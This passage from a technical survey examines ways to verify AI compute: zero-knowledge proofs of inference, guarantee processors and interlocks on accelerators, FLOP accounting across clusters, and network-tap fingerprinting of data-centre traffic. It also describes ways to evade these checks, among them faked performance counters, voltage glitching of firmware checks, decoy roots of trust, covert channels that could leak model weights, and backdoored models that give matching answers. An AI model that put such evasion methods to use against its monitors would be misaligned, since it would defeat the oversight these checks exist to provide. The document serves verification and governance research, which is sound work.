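The prover then has to commit to these values, either by encoding and hashing them or by combining them with points on an elliptic curve. In one hash-based scheme, committing to 268 million numbers and proving a statement about them took 463 seconds on a server CPU.

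Finally, the data may not fit in the accelerator's memory, which can stop a proof altogether. A fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-weight model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte card has, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card. Moving the data is a smaller problem, taking at most 8% of the time in measurements by Xia and colleagues.

Which step takes longest depends on the proof system and the length of the input. In zkLLM, the slowest step for an input of 1,024 word fragments was proving facts about committed data, which took 36% of the time. For 2,048 word fragments, it was computing the intermediate values, which took 44%. In VeriLoRA, the work on the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length, while the corresponding work on intermediate values grew from 6 to 55 seconds as the input got longer.

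### Circuits that speed up proofs

A circuit that makes proofs has a big advantage over an integrity engine or a trusted checker, because the verifier doesn't have to trust it. A backdoor could leak the weights or stop the circuit from producing proofs, but it couldn't make a false proof pass. A provider could therefore buy the circuit from any manufacturer, including one its customers distrust.

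Xia and colleagues review twenty designs, some new chips and others programs for existing GPUs or TPUs. The table shows what exists for each part of the work.

| Part of the work | Example | Reported speed-up | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field arithmetic | TensorZKP, which uses a GPU's matrix circuits | 36 times, compared with ordinary GPU code | Needs a proof system designed for it |
| Sumcheck | PipeSC, a dedicated circuit | 5 times, compared with a GPU | Covers only this step |
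| Commitments | A hash-based design on an FPGA | Up to 264 times, compared with a CPU | Makes a whole proof only 3.9 times as fast |
| Intermediate values | ZKPoG, a GPU program | 12.7 times, compared with earlier GPU programs | No test on a neural network |
| Lookup tables | No design built around them | None | Took 27 to 39% of VeriLoRA's time |
| Data movement | No published design that commits to data as it crosses the network | None | Remains a proposal |

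The largest speedups reported in this field are usually relative to CPUs. SZKP, a chip design for general proofs, is more than 400 times as fast as a CPU but only 12 times as fast as a GPU. The GPU comparison is the relevant one because AI providers already own GPUs.

A fast circuit for one step also leaves the other steps unchanged. If a chip did zkLLM's largest step for 1,024 word fragments instantly, the remaining 64% of the work would take as long as before, so the whole proof would be only about 1.6 times as fast. Similarly, Chimera, a GPU program, made sumcheck eight times as fast, but whole proofs became only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast because the commitments were now the slowest part.

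Only three of the twenty designs were tested on machine-learning models, all of them convolutional networks, an older type used mainly for images. The results for one of the three came from a simulated chip. None of the twenty reuses the commitment to a model's weights between requests, although the weights don't change. Nine mainly speed up two operations from older proof systems, while the provers for large language models rely on sumcheck and lookup tables.

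Proof systems change every few years, so a specialised chip could be obsolete before it reaches a data centre. Adapting the model to the hardware that providers already have may make more sense. If a model used whole numbers that the proof system could accept directly, the accelerator's ordinary matrix circuits would produce the intermediate values for the proof while computing the customer's answer. Xia and colleagues suggest this as a research goal, but it is unclear whether such number formats would be accurate enough for training.

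### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

Proofs can also help someone whose trusted chip is too slow to run the model. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby et al., 2016) describes a buyer who can't trust the most advanced chip factories but may have access to a trusted factory that makes only older, inefficient chips. In the paper's design, a fast chip from the untrusted factory performs the computation and proves the result, and a slow chip from the trusted factory checks the proof. The system, Zebra, uses a protocol based on sumcheck.

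Using a trusted chip to check an untrusted one is worthwhile only if the two together cost less to run than doing the whole computation on the trusted chip. Wahby and colleagues found that their Zebra design met this condition for some computations. It works best when the untrusted chip is far more advanced than the trusted one and the computation is large, regular and easy to express in field arithmetic. The buyer also has to repeat the same computation many times to make up for the work of preparing the check.

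A language model is large and repetitive, so it meets several of these conditions, though its non-linear functions fit less well. A bigger obstacle is how large the efficiency gap between the GPU and the trusted chip must be. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times, so the GPU would have to be more than 72 times as efficient as the trusted chip before a proof saved any resources, even if checking it took no computation. In Slalom's tests on small networks, the GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the TEE. If the gap were no wider than that, the trusted chip might as well run the model itself.

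Checking a proof also takes time. FlashProve's verifier needs 21 seconds on one CPU thread for a request that a GPU can prove in about nine, so a single-threaded trusted processor would fall behind one GPU. If the trusted chip sits next to the accelerator and is allowed to use the weights, Freivalds' check should take far less computation than a full proof.

Ganji proposes a similar arrangement for AI accelerators, in which a secure processor accepts an answer only after checking the accelerator's proof. Her team had no demonstration when she presented the idea in May 2025. The arrangement seems more useful when the trusted chip and the accelerator are far apart. A customer's own computer can serve as the slow trusted chip, and it doesn't need to hold the model or be in the same building as the GPU.

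### Will proofs or trusted hardware serve frontier models first?

The main argument for trusted hardware is that zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI and recommends building verification into the chips. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of large models, argues that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are efficient and versatile, while approaches based on zero-knowledge proofs don't meet all the requirements. It also says that Laminator, an earlier TEE-based system, doesn't scale to language models, partly because their datasets don't fit in the protected memory.

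Providers can already buy confidential GPUs, and well-configured inference on them runs only a few percent slower. A provider with 100 GPUs would need roughly 7,200 more to prove every answer at FlashProve's overhead. Trusted hardware is clearly more practical for a service that has to cover all its traffic today.

Supporters of proofs respond that the two options don't offer the same protection. Yogev Bar-On, Attestable's chief executive, told CTech, "We do not require the parties to trust each other." The argument is strong when the provider owns the machine, because the provider could use an interposer to forge a TEE's report but not a proof. Ganji rejects the claim that cryptographic methods can't scale, and FlashProve's speed makes her position easier to defend than it was in 2025. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs could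 help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

The provider also doesn't have to prove every answer. It could serve the whole-number model at normal speed and produce a proof only when a customer or inspector later asks for one. If they asked about one answer in 1,000, chosen at random, the overhead would fall from 72 times to about 7%, and the provider with 100 GPUs would need about seven more. As with sampled blocks of weights, 459 proofs are enough for a 99% chance of catching a provider that uses another model for 1% of its answers, which at this rate means serving 459,000 answers.

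Spot checks like these would probably miss a single altered answer, but a customer can request a proof of a particular answer. Such proofs already look practical for short requests to models that use whole-number arithmetic. Frontier models handle much longer inputs, and their developers would first have to accept whole-number arithmetic.

IFP's other argument for hardware is that without security built into the chip, an operator has many cheap ways to undermine monitoring. These don't work against a proof of an answer, but the operator can still run a second job that nobody asks it to prove. An inspector looking for undeclared training therefore has to watch the machine itself, however efficient proofs become.

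## How would a guarantee processor verify an accelerator's whole workload?

An inspector who wants to rule out a hidden second job needs a record of everything the accelerator did, including undeclared work. Petrie and Aarne propose getting that record from a guarantee processor, which would sit with the accelerator inside a secure enclosure. They call this arrangement a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It is flexible because authorised parties could update the guarantee processor's software after the chips enter service, to add checks for rules that nobody had thought of when the chips were made.

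The guarantee processor would examine the work on site and sign a short certificate with the result. Without seeing the model's weights, its code or the exact number of operations, an inspector could learn that a company had trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The researcher David Dalrymple originally imagined chips that would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by themselves and never report to anyone. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), including Dalrymple, judge that version probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't observe malicious intent, and states would have to trust that the software and the enclosure were almost flawless before anyone had used them widely. The revised proposal lets owners use the guarantee processor only to prove claims, and makes automatic enforcement optional.

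### What the guarantee processor would read

Petrie and Aarne list five kinds of measurement. Each has gaps, so the guarantee processor would ideally combine several.

| What it reads | What this could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Weights, intermediate results and the model's architecture | An owner may be able to falsify reads that travel over PCIe |
| Instructions | Which kernels the accelerator received | The accelerator may not follow them |
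| Network traffic | How accelerators combine their work | Work that stays inside one accelerator doesn't appear |
| Performance counters | Numbers of operations and memory accesses | An owner may be able to alter them through the firmware |
| Power use | How hard the accelerator is working | Different jobs can use similar amounts of power |

NVIDIA's H100 already has performance counters. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a determined owner, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging rather than to resist tampering.

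Faking one measurement is much easier than faking all of them consistently. A provider that secretly served the 70-billion-weight model instead of the 405-billion one would do only about a sixth of the arithmetic for each word fragment. To hide this, it would have to fake the counts of the missing operations and the matching power and traffic measurements.

### Where it could sit

A guarantee processor would have the best access to the workload if it sat on the accelerator die. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly already contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. A firmware update could in principle turn one of them into a guarantee processor. Signals that never leave the die are hard to tamper with, but NVIDIA keeps the design of these processors secret, so outsiders would have trouble auditing them. A dedicated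 block on the die, or a chiplet (a separate small die in the same package), could have a public design.

Another option is to put the guarantee processor in the HBM, where Samsung and other memory makers are trying to add computing circuits. It could read the weights directly, and the same design could work with accelerators from several manufacturers. However, current HBM has little or no programmable computing ability.

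Petrie and Aarne think the most promising component for an outside group to modify is the network interface controller, or network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. It handles all the traffic to other servers on its network and can also read HBM. Recent cards already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and handle up to 100 gigabytes per second. The card and the accelerator can also come from different companies. Amazon, for example, uses its own network cards with NVIDIA's racks.

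The easiest component to replace is the server's management module, a plug-in board that already monitors things like power. But it isn't on the data's path, which makes it easier for an owner to feed it false readings.

### Why put it in the way of the data?

An interlock is a guarantee component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. The accelerator can't receive weights, prompts or training data by any other route, and the result of a secret computation is of no use to anyone until it leaves the accelerator. The inspector can therefore treat the accelerator as a black box, which matters for new chips and for manufacturers that don't want to share their designs.

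The inspector can also learn things from the traffic that no single accelerator would reveal. An accelerator mostly multiplies matrices, whatever the job, so the inspector has to know what 10,000 of them send each other to tell whether they are answering separate customers or training one model together.

In the earlier example, the provider loads the large model at nine and replaces it with the small one at ten. The TPM's record would not show the swap, but an interlock would log the second model as it arrived. If the provider loaded both models at nine, the interlock would log both, but the traffic alone wouldn't show which one produced a particular answer. To determine that, the guarantee processor would need to read the memory or recompute a sample of the operations.

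The position of the interlock determines how much data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its HBM, 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. An interlock in the network card only has to keep up with the PCIe traffic, but it misses the NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same rack. This would be acceptable if the secure enclosure surrounded the whole rack, because the rack would then be the black box.

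However, data can enter a rack through more than one network. NVIDIA's NVL72 uses one network to exchange data with other racks, a second to reach the internet and stored weights, and a third to manage the machines. An interlock on the first alone would leave the owner two other ways to send data in.

A slow interlock would also slow the accelerator, because data has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne expect the interlock might need an upgrade whenever accelerators get faster. They suggest a simpler version that only reads a buffer on the data path and leaves the encryption to other circuits. Passing all the chip's data through a guarantee processor could reduce performance, and Ansari calls the size of that effect an open engineering question that the published literature hasn't addressed.

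### Forming an encrypted cluster

A large job needs many accelerators, so their interlocks have to agree on which machines are taking part and protect the data sent between them. Petrie and Aarne's protocol works as follows.

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others, with an ID for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices that it will send data to.
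3. It looks up their public keys. In one version, it asks an outside authority, which returns the keys with a certificate of approval and can set limits on bandwidth or time. In the other, it uses a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts this session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
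6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys it receives. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with the senders.
7. It loads the approved session keys into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

Suppose an operator declares a cluster of 1,000 accelerators for answering queries, then tries to add 1,000 more for a secret training run. The extra machines have no session keys, so they can't read the cluster's traffic or send data that it will accept. If the protocol uses an outside authority, the authority also learns the size of every cluster before the job starts.

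Each accelerator uses one session key for everything it sends, because it often sends the same data to many others. If 1,000 accelerators all communicate with each other, they need 1,000 session keys, rather than the 499,500 they would need with a separate key for each pair. But an attacker who breaks into one device gets the session key of every accelerator that sends data to it, and can use those keys to read that traffic or impersonate the senders. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a hash of its past messages with its private key, which the attacker wouldn't have.

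Some network switches add up numbers from several accelerators as the data passes through. They can't do this with encrypted data, so they would need guarantee processors too.

### How much work is the encryption?

The protocol uses AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and adds a tag for detecting changes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 50 operations per byte, since it applies 14 rounds of four operations each. They add 50% for the tag, for a total of 75. To find the share of an H100's capacity this work would use, they multiply that total by the bandwidth and divide by the chip's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second.

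| Traffic | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of the H100's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3% |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11% |

The published formula for PCIe mistakenly uses HBM's bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second, which would give 11%, but the stated result of 0.5% is correct for PCIe's 128 gigabytes per second.

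These are order-of-magnitude figures. AES mostly substitutes and mixes bytes, which matrix circuits aren't built to do, so an H100 couldn't give up 3% of its matrix capacity to encrypt NVLink. The percentages roughly indicate how much circuitry and power the encryption might need, though a dedicated circuit might need less.

The encryption need not add much delay, because the circuit can prepare a random-looking pad before the data arrives and then combine the two with XOR, which is almost instant. But each pad depends on a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key, since a single repeat could let an attacker work out the key.

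If an interlock can't keep up, it could authenticate only some blocks. A secret seed shared by the sender and receiver would determine which blocks carry real tags and which carry fakes. With real tags on one block in 100, the work falls by a factor of about 100, but an attacker who changes one block has at least a 99% chance of escaping detection. The data also travels unencrypted.

### Four ways to check a claim

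Once the guarantee processor has trustworthy data, it still has to check whether the data fits the claim. Yonadav Shavit proposed the most straightforward method in 2023. At random moments, the device takes a snapshot of the accelerator's memory and keeps its hash in secure hardware. An auditor later asks for the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the memory changed between them, and checks them against the hashes. A developer who doesn't know when the snapshots will happen can't clean up the memory beforehand.

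The hash is short, but the developer has to store the snapshot, which could be 80 gigabytes for an H100. One snapshot from each of 10,000 accelerators would take 800 terabytes. The auditor also sees the developer's secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying the auditor's access until the secrets are less valuable, or keeping the logs sealed unless there is an incident.

Automatic scanning reveals less and requires no changes to the developer's software. The guarantee processor classifies each job by properties such as power, memory use and communication patterns. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. If that meant a 5% error rate on honest jobs, 10,000 of them would trigger 500 false alarms. Ansari also notes that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against people trying to fool them. An owner who has the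 classifier could keep changing a forbidden job until it passes. The risk of being caught later might deter some owners, because an inspector could rerun an improved classifier on the old logs.

In the method that Petrie and Aarne think most deserves ambitious research, the developer declares the job's compute graph, which shows its operations and how data moves between them. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the operations, and the interlocks confirm the transfers. The developer can declare the whole graph in advance if the job always follows the same steps. A mixture-of-experts model chooses its steps as it runs, so the developer has to declare each operation as it happens.

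Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs 10 kernels per second and that each kernel takes one kilobyte to describe in the log. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then produce a gigabyte of log data per second, too much for every device to keep a full copy for long.

Even that looks optimistic for a model answering customers. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single step of text generation took 181 kernels. At 20 steps per second, that would be 3,620 kernels per second, and the cluster would produce about 360 gigabytes of log. The sequence is nearly the same at every step, so the log could store it once and count the repetitions. Petrie and Aarne instead propose that the devices analyse the graph in pieces and pass on summaries.

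The last option is to make the accelerator available only through a restricted programming interface. The interface might, for example, forbid loops whose length depends on the data or require developers to state the number of layers before a job can start. This makes checking much easier and avoids most false alarms, but developers have to adapt their software. A restricted interface probably suits a company that serves the same model every day better than one that is still trying out new designs. Adapting an existing library such as PyTorch would be the quickest way to build the interface, but PyTorch wasn't designed to resist attack.

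### Counting operations across many accelerators

The number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model is a rough measure of its capabilities, and some laws rely on it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. As Ansari points out, regulators currently depend on the developers' own figures.

Adding up the work of several accelerators can count the same operations twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000. If each device keeps a single running total, B reports 3,000, which includes A's 2,000. A then adds this to its own 2,000, and the count rises to 5,000.

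Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a list with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work may have influenced its data.

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again, so that it starts with an empty memory.
2. The interlock gives itself a new session ID and sets its own count to zero.
3. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its entire list.
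4. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators that are new to it. For the others, it keeps whichever count is higher.

The next table continues the example with a third accelerator, C.

| Event | Resulting list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A's list: A 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 | B's list: A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends its result to A, which performs 500 | A's list: A 2,500, B 1,000 | 3,500 |
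| A and B both send results to C, which performs 100 | C's list: A 2,500, B 1,000, C 100 | 3,600 |

In the last step, C receives two counts for A, 2,500 and 2,000. It keeps the higher one, so it doesn't count any work twice.

Each entry takes up about 28 bytes, so a list for a million accelerators is about 30 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes of data that accelerators exchange in a training run, and a network card that sends 100 gigabytes per second can send the list in 0.3 milliseconds. For a 72-GPU rack, the list would be two kilobytes.

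An accelerator may keep computing while it sends a long message, which would make the attached list out of date. The interlock can add an allowance for this extra work and stop the message if the accelerator exceeds it. The method also misses work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts at generating training examples. It is only as accurate as each interlock's count of its own accelerator's operations, which might come from performance counters, the kernels or power use.

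### Laundering operations through outside data

An owner could try to reset the count by training a model up to the limit, saving the weights elsewhere and loading them into a new run as "training data". To prevent this, the interlock hashes all data from outside the cluster and adds each hash to the list. An auditor can later confirm that they inspected that data and that people produced it.

Alternatively, the rules could require outside data to be old. The owner would publish the data's hash, perhaps on a public blockchain, and wait three months before using the data. If each run is limited to 10^26 operations, reaching 10^27 takes ten runs. Petrie and Aarne put the total delay at 30 months, though ten runs have only nine waits between them, which makes 27 months. Either delay would be a serious obstacle. For accelerators trying to work on the same model in parallel, a delay of a few seconds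 might be enough, because they have to exchange data constantly.

Customers can't wait three months for a model to process each prompt, so Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of unexplained data and log how much arrives. The allowance would have to cover the whole cluster rather than each accelerator separately. If each accelerator could accept 100 megabytes a day, one would need almost four years to take in the 140 gigabytes of the 70-billion-weight model, but 10,000 could split the data and take it in within four hours.

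The counts can also support claim 4, that the machine ran nothing else. Petrie and colleagues describe how guarantee processors could issue signed receipts for each job. A developer could then show that the receipts add up to the data centre's total capacity. They call this method compute accounting.

The sum will fall short even for an honest developer, because accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose 10,000 accelerators can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and a month's receipts account for 40% of the operations they could have performed. The missing 60% is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU's threshold. It could be waiting time or a secret training run. The interlocks make a secret run less plausible, since the accelerators would have to exchange data through them to train a large model together.

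### Workload certificates and false inputs

Accelerators might also be able to produce such records without a separate guarantee processor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "hardware-backed workload certificates", which rely on security features in the accelerator and the CPU. Secure boot ensures that the chips run only approved system software. An operator loading a job declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software compares this declaration with the code and how data moves, and signs a certificate that links the result to a particular model, program and set of inputs.

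AICert's record covers only the training runs that someone chooses to run through AICert. Here, the software that makes the certificates would always be running, so an operator couldn't leave out a job it wanted to hide. The verifier would need evidence that nobody replaced the software between checks. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter on the chip that goes up whenever the chip runs without the approved firmware and never goes down. They also suggest sending the chip queries at random times and requiring answers too quickly for anyone to restore the approved firmware first.

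However, the system software can certify only the data the hardware gives it. A malicious CPU could give it the declared program to hash and send a different program to the accelerator. A malicious accelerator could keep a copy of the large model to return whenever the software reads its memory, while using the small one to answer customers. In both cases the certificate would be false even though its signature was genuine.

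This would require a chip designed to deceive, so a customer of a company that buys its GPUs from NVIDIA has little reason to fear it. It matters more between rival countries, when one side has to trust chips the other designed. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip could contain an open, carefully checked root of trust that is a decoy with no working connection to the rest of the chip. The designer could also understate the chip's speed. If a chip could run 20% faster than specified, its owner could hide that much extra work, and the declared work would still account for the chip's full specified capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or scanning a sample and calculating their speed from the circuits.

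An interlock would be harder to fool because it reads the traffic directly instead of relying on what the accelerator reports. It still can't monitor what happens inside the accelerator, so an accelerator that misreports its work could give whoever rechecks it false inputs that match the false results.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough for certificates between states. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits after production, so a serious flaw could require replacing millions of accelerators. Mainly for this reason, they also consider separate devices, such as network taps, that someone other than the chip's manufacturer can build.

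### Integrated, retrofitted, firmware or software?

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to introduce these checks.

| Route | What changes | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The manufacturer adds a guarantee processor to the die or circuit board | Best security and access to data | Slowest, and no help for existing chips |
| Retrofitted hardware | The operator adds or replaces a part, such as the network card | Works with existing accelerators | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
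| Firmware | The manufacturer reprograms processors already in the machine | Quick, and hard to tamper with from outside the die | Outsiders can't easily audit it |
| Software | The operator runs checking software in a TEE | Quickest | The owner can run other software without the checks |

Retrofitted hardware currently conflicts with confidential computing. NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read HBM directly, but its confidential mode blocks them. Unless NVIDIA changes this, an operator may have to choose between a confidential GPU and a plug-in guarantee processor that can read the weights. Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA might have to change it anyway for confidential computing to work efficiently across several servers.

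An attacker with physical access can target the firmware by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check can pass by mistake, and the chip then runs whatever firmware the attacker supplied.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the changes for integrated hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They combine this with an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, which suggests that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one appears. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, accelerators with guarantee processors would displace the others between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar earlier estimate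 of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade. Integrated hardware can no longer meet that date. An outside project that modified the network card could take two to four years if the modified card fitted easily into existing systems. Petrie and Aarne say the main uncertainty is whether it would.

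Supporters of flexHEG hoped in 2024 for prototypes by the end of 2025, but progress has been slower. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing prototype that takes detailed power measurements, which does much less than an interlock that controls an accelerator's data. A year later, Ansari still classed flexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype.

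The work doesn't look enormous by industry standards. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap describes an outside project that would cost 10 to 100 million dollars and cover a tamper-evident enclosure, an open guarantee processor, the compute graph and the automatic checks. Their estimates for the parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them into a working system.

### Would manufacturers and operators cooperate?

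Manufacturers have reason to resist integrated hardware, which would require them to change their chips and probably reveal parts of the design. Firmware updates also need a signature from the component's maker. Treating the accelerator as a black box reduces this dependence on manufacturers. But the companies that run the largest data centres have built their own network hardware and software, and replacing it with a flexHEG version would be expensive.

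Petrie and colleagues expect demand for other kinds of security to pay for much of the early development. AI companies want to protect their weights from theft, and the US government wants to know where exported chips go. Under pressure from export controls, NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service mandatory for some foreign customers. This gives the argument some support, though the service checks far less than a guarantee processor would.

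Nobody knows yet what the hardware would cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a 1 to 2% increase in cost in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support. The hardware could cost more if rival countries insisted on having a guarantee processor from each side. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the example of the added cost rising from 5% to 10%, and argue that this wouldn't ruin the proposal. For 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, that rise would be $15 million.

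### Who controls the updates?

A flexHEG is flexible because its rules can be updated, but this gives a lot of power to whoever signs the updates. They could add a rule that slows a rival's chips or turns them off. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for one authority to be able to disable their chips remotely.

Proponents would require several signatures for each update. If five governments held keys and an update needed four signatures, no government could impose a rule alone. But any two could block an update, including one that fixed a security flaw. Petrie and Aarne suggest varying the threshold by type of update, so that a small change to a setting would need fewer signatures than a new system.

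An owner could also refuse to install an update. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could require a new licence every few months and stop the accelerator if none arrived. Whoever issues the licences could then shut down the accelerator by withholding one. The designers could add a permanent basic mode in which the accelerator still runs without a licence, but more slowly. But if someone later found a security flaw in this mode, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

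None of this is necessary if the guarantee processor only verifies claims. Each certificate can state which version of the rules the processor used, and a verifier can reject any certificate that used an old version. That is enough for a customer who wants to know which model answered them, or for an inspector whose government has other ways to respond to a violation.

### Would it become a surveillance system?

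Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation "would have significant potential for abuse". Their main defence is that an agreement could require several major states to approve every rule, making it hard for one state to use the system for its own ends. They also argue that a version without enforcement would give states no new power to coerce anyone, and that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance.

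The point about existing surveillance is weak, because a state that wants to monitor a data centre today has to send people or break in, and both are expensive. A monitor built into every accelerator would make surveillance much cheaper for anyone who gained control of the updates.

The guarantee processor can protect privacy by doing its checks locally and releasing only a short result. But some claims, such as that a model is safe, may be too vague for the processor to test, and an auditor would then need the detailed logs. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting the auditor read them only in a controlled room, under the developer's supervision. Early versions would probably also need physical inspections, which require a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

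A guarantee processor also can't detect what people do with the results. If a model finds a flaw in a computer system, the computation looks the same whether the user plans to repair the flaw or exploit it.

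## Can an accelerator be verified from outside?

A guarantee processor is also a chip, so two rival states would have to agree on who designs and makes it. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* says that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and got no further than extremely simple chips. The paper recommends leaving the accelerators as they are and monitoring the wires around them with simple devices that each side can check.

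### Fingerprinting the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a design that applies this idea to a whole data centre.

1. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through a gateway. Passive optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so both sides can observe the traffic they need to check.
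2. A network tap, a device that captures passing data, hashes the traffic in groups of packets.
3. The hashes go to the inspector over a separate fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else left the building.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them. The operator sends it to a separate, guarded facility, which hashes it again and reruns the computation.
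6. The facility tells the inspector whether the results match, without revealing the data.

The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, with no electronics, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The chip that computes the hashes can belong to the inspector, because the operator sees everything the chip sends out.

As with blocks of weights, the inspector needs to check only a small random sample. Checking 3,200 hashes gives a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in 1,000.

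Hashing packets in groups of 100 helps protect customers' privacy. If a hash covered only one word fragment in a standard wrapper, the inspector could hash every fragment in the model's vocabulary, about 200,000 of them, and read customers' answers by comparing the results. With 100 packets per hash, there are too many possible combinations to try.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would need to store at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year. Hard drives for that would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

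### Why the gateway rewrites packets

The hashes cover the contents of the packets, but an operator could still hide messages in the packet headers or in the timing between packets. The gateway device therefore overwrites every header field that the sender can choose freely and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

Some of these fields must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connection. But whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR. If the operator picked 0110 and the inspector 1011, the gateway would use 1101. The result is random as long as one side chose randomly, and neither can change its number after seeing the other's. The devices prepare these numbers in advance, so generating them doesn't delay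 packets.

The answers can still carry hidden messages, because a replay has to tolerate small rounding differences. That tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per word fragment. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Replays that match exactly would remove this channel.

### Has anyone built it?

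Nobody appears to have built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues call it "conceptual for now". They expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second.

Most of the parts exist. Stock exchanges use network taps to record trades, and researchers at Rice University have used a programmable network switch to build a device that rewrites packet headers. A treaty would probably need fixed FPGA circuits to rewrite the headers, and Cankaya writes that nobody has made these yet.

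The estimate of a few months seems reasonable for a demonstration with one or two servers. It doesn't include securing a real data centre against hidden radios, extra cables or signals sent through the power lines, and the whole design depends on that.

### What a replay shows about the weights

Suppose a customer sends a question to the provider that advertises the 405-billion-weight model. The tap hashes the question and the answer along with the rest of the traffic. Weeks later, the inspector picks that hash. The provider must then supply the original data, the weights, and settings such as the random seed and which requests the GPU processed together.

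The facility first checks that the data matches the logged hash. It should also hash the weights and compare the result with the developer's signed hash, because otherwise the provider could supply the small model for the replay too. It then runs the model on the question, using a machine that never receives the logged answer and so can't copy it. A small trusted device compares the new answer with the logged one.

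In Cankaya's version, the facility is inside the operator's data centre but has no connection to the other machines. It contains three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party, and releases a verdict only if all three agree. An operator that can't produce the data fails outright. If the answers differ, the two sides have to investigate, because a technical fault could also be responsible.

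If the 70-billion-parameter model had generated the logged answer, the replay would almost certainly produce different text. A match shows that the declared weights produce this answer to this question, which supports claim 3, that the output came from the declared computation.

It provides much less evidence about claims 1 and 2, because different weights can produce the same words. For example, a copy with a backdoor might answer every ordinary question exactly as the original does. Cankaya suggests also logging hashes of some intermediate values, which could differ even when the words are the same.

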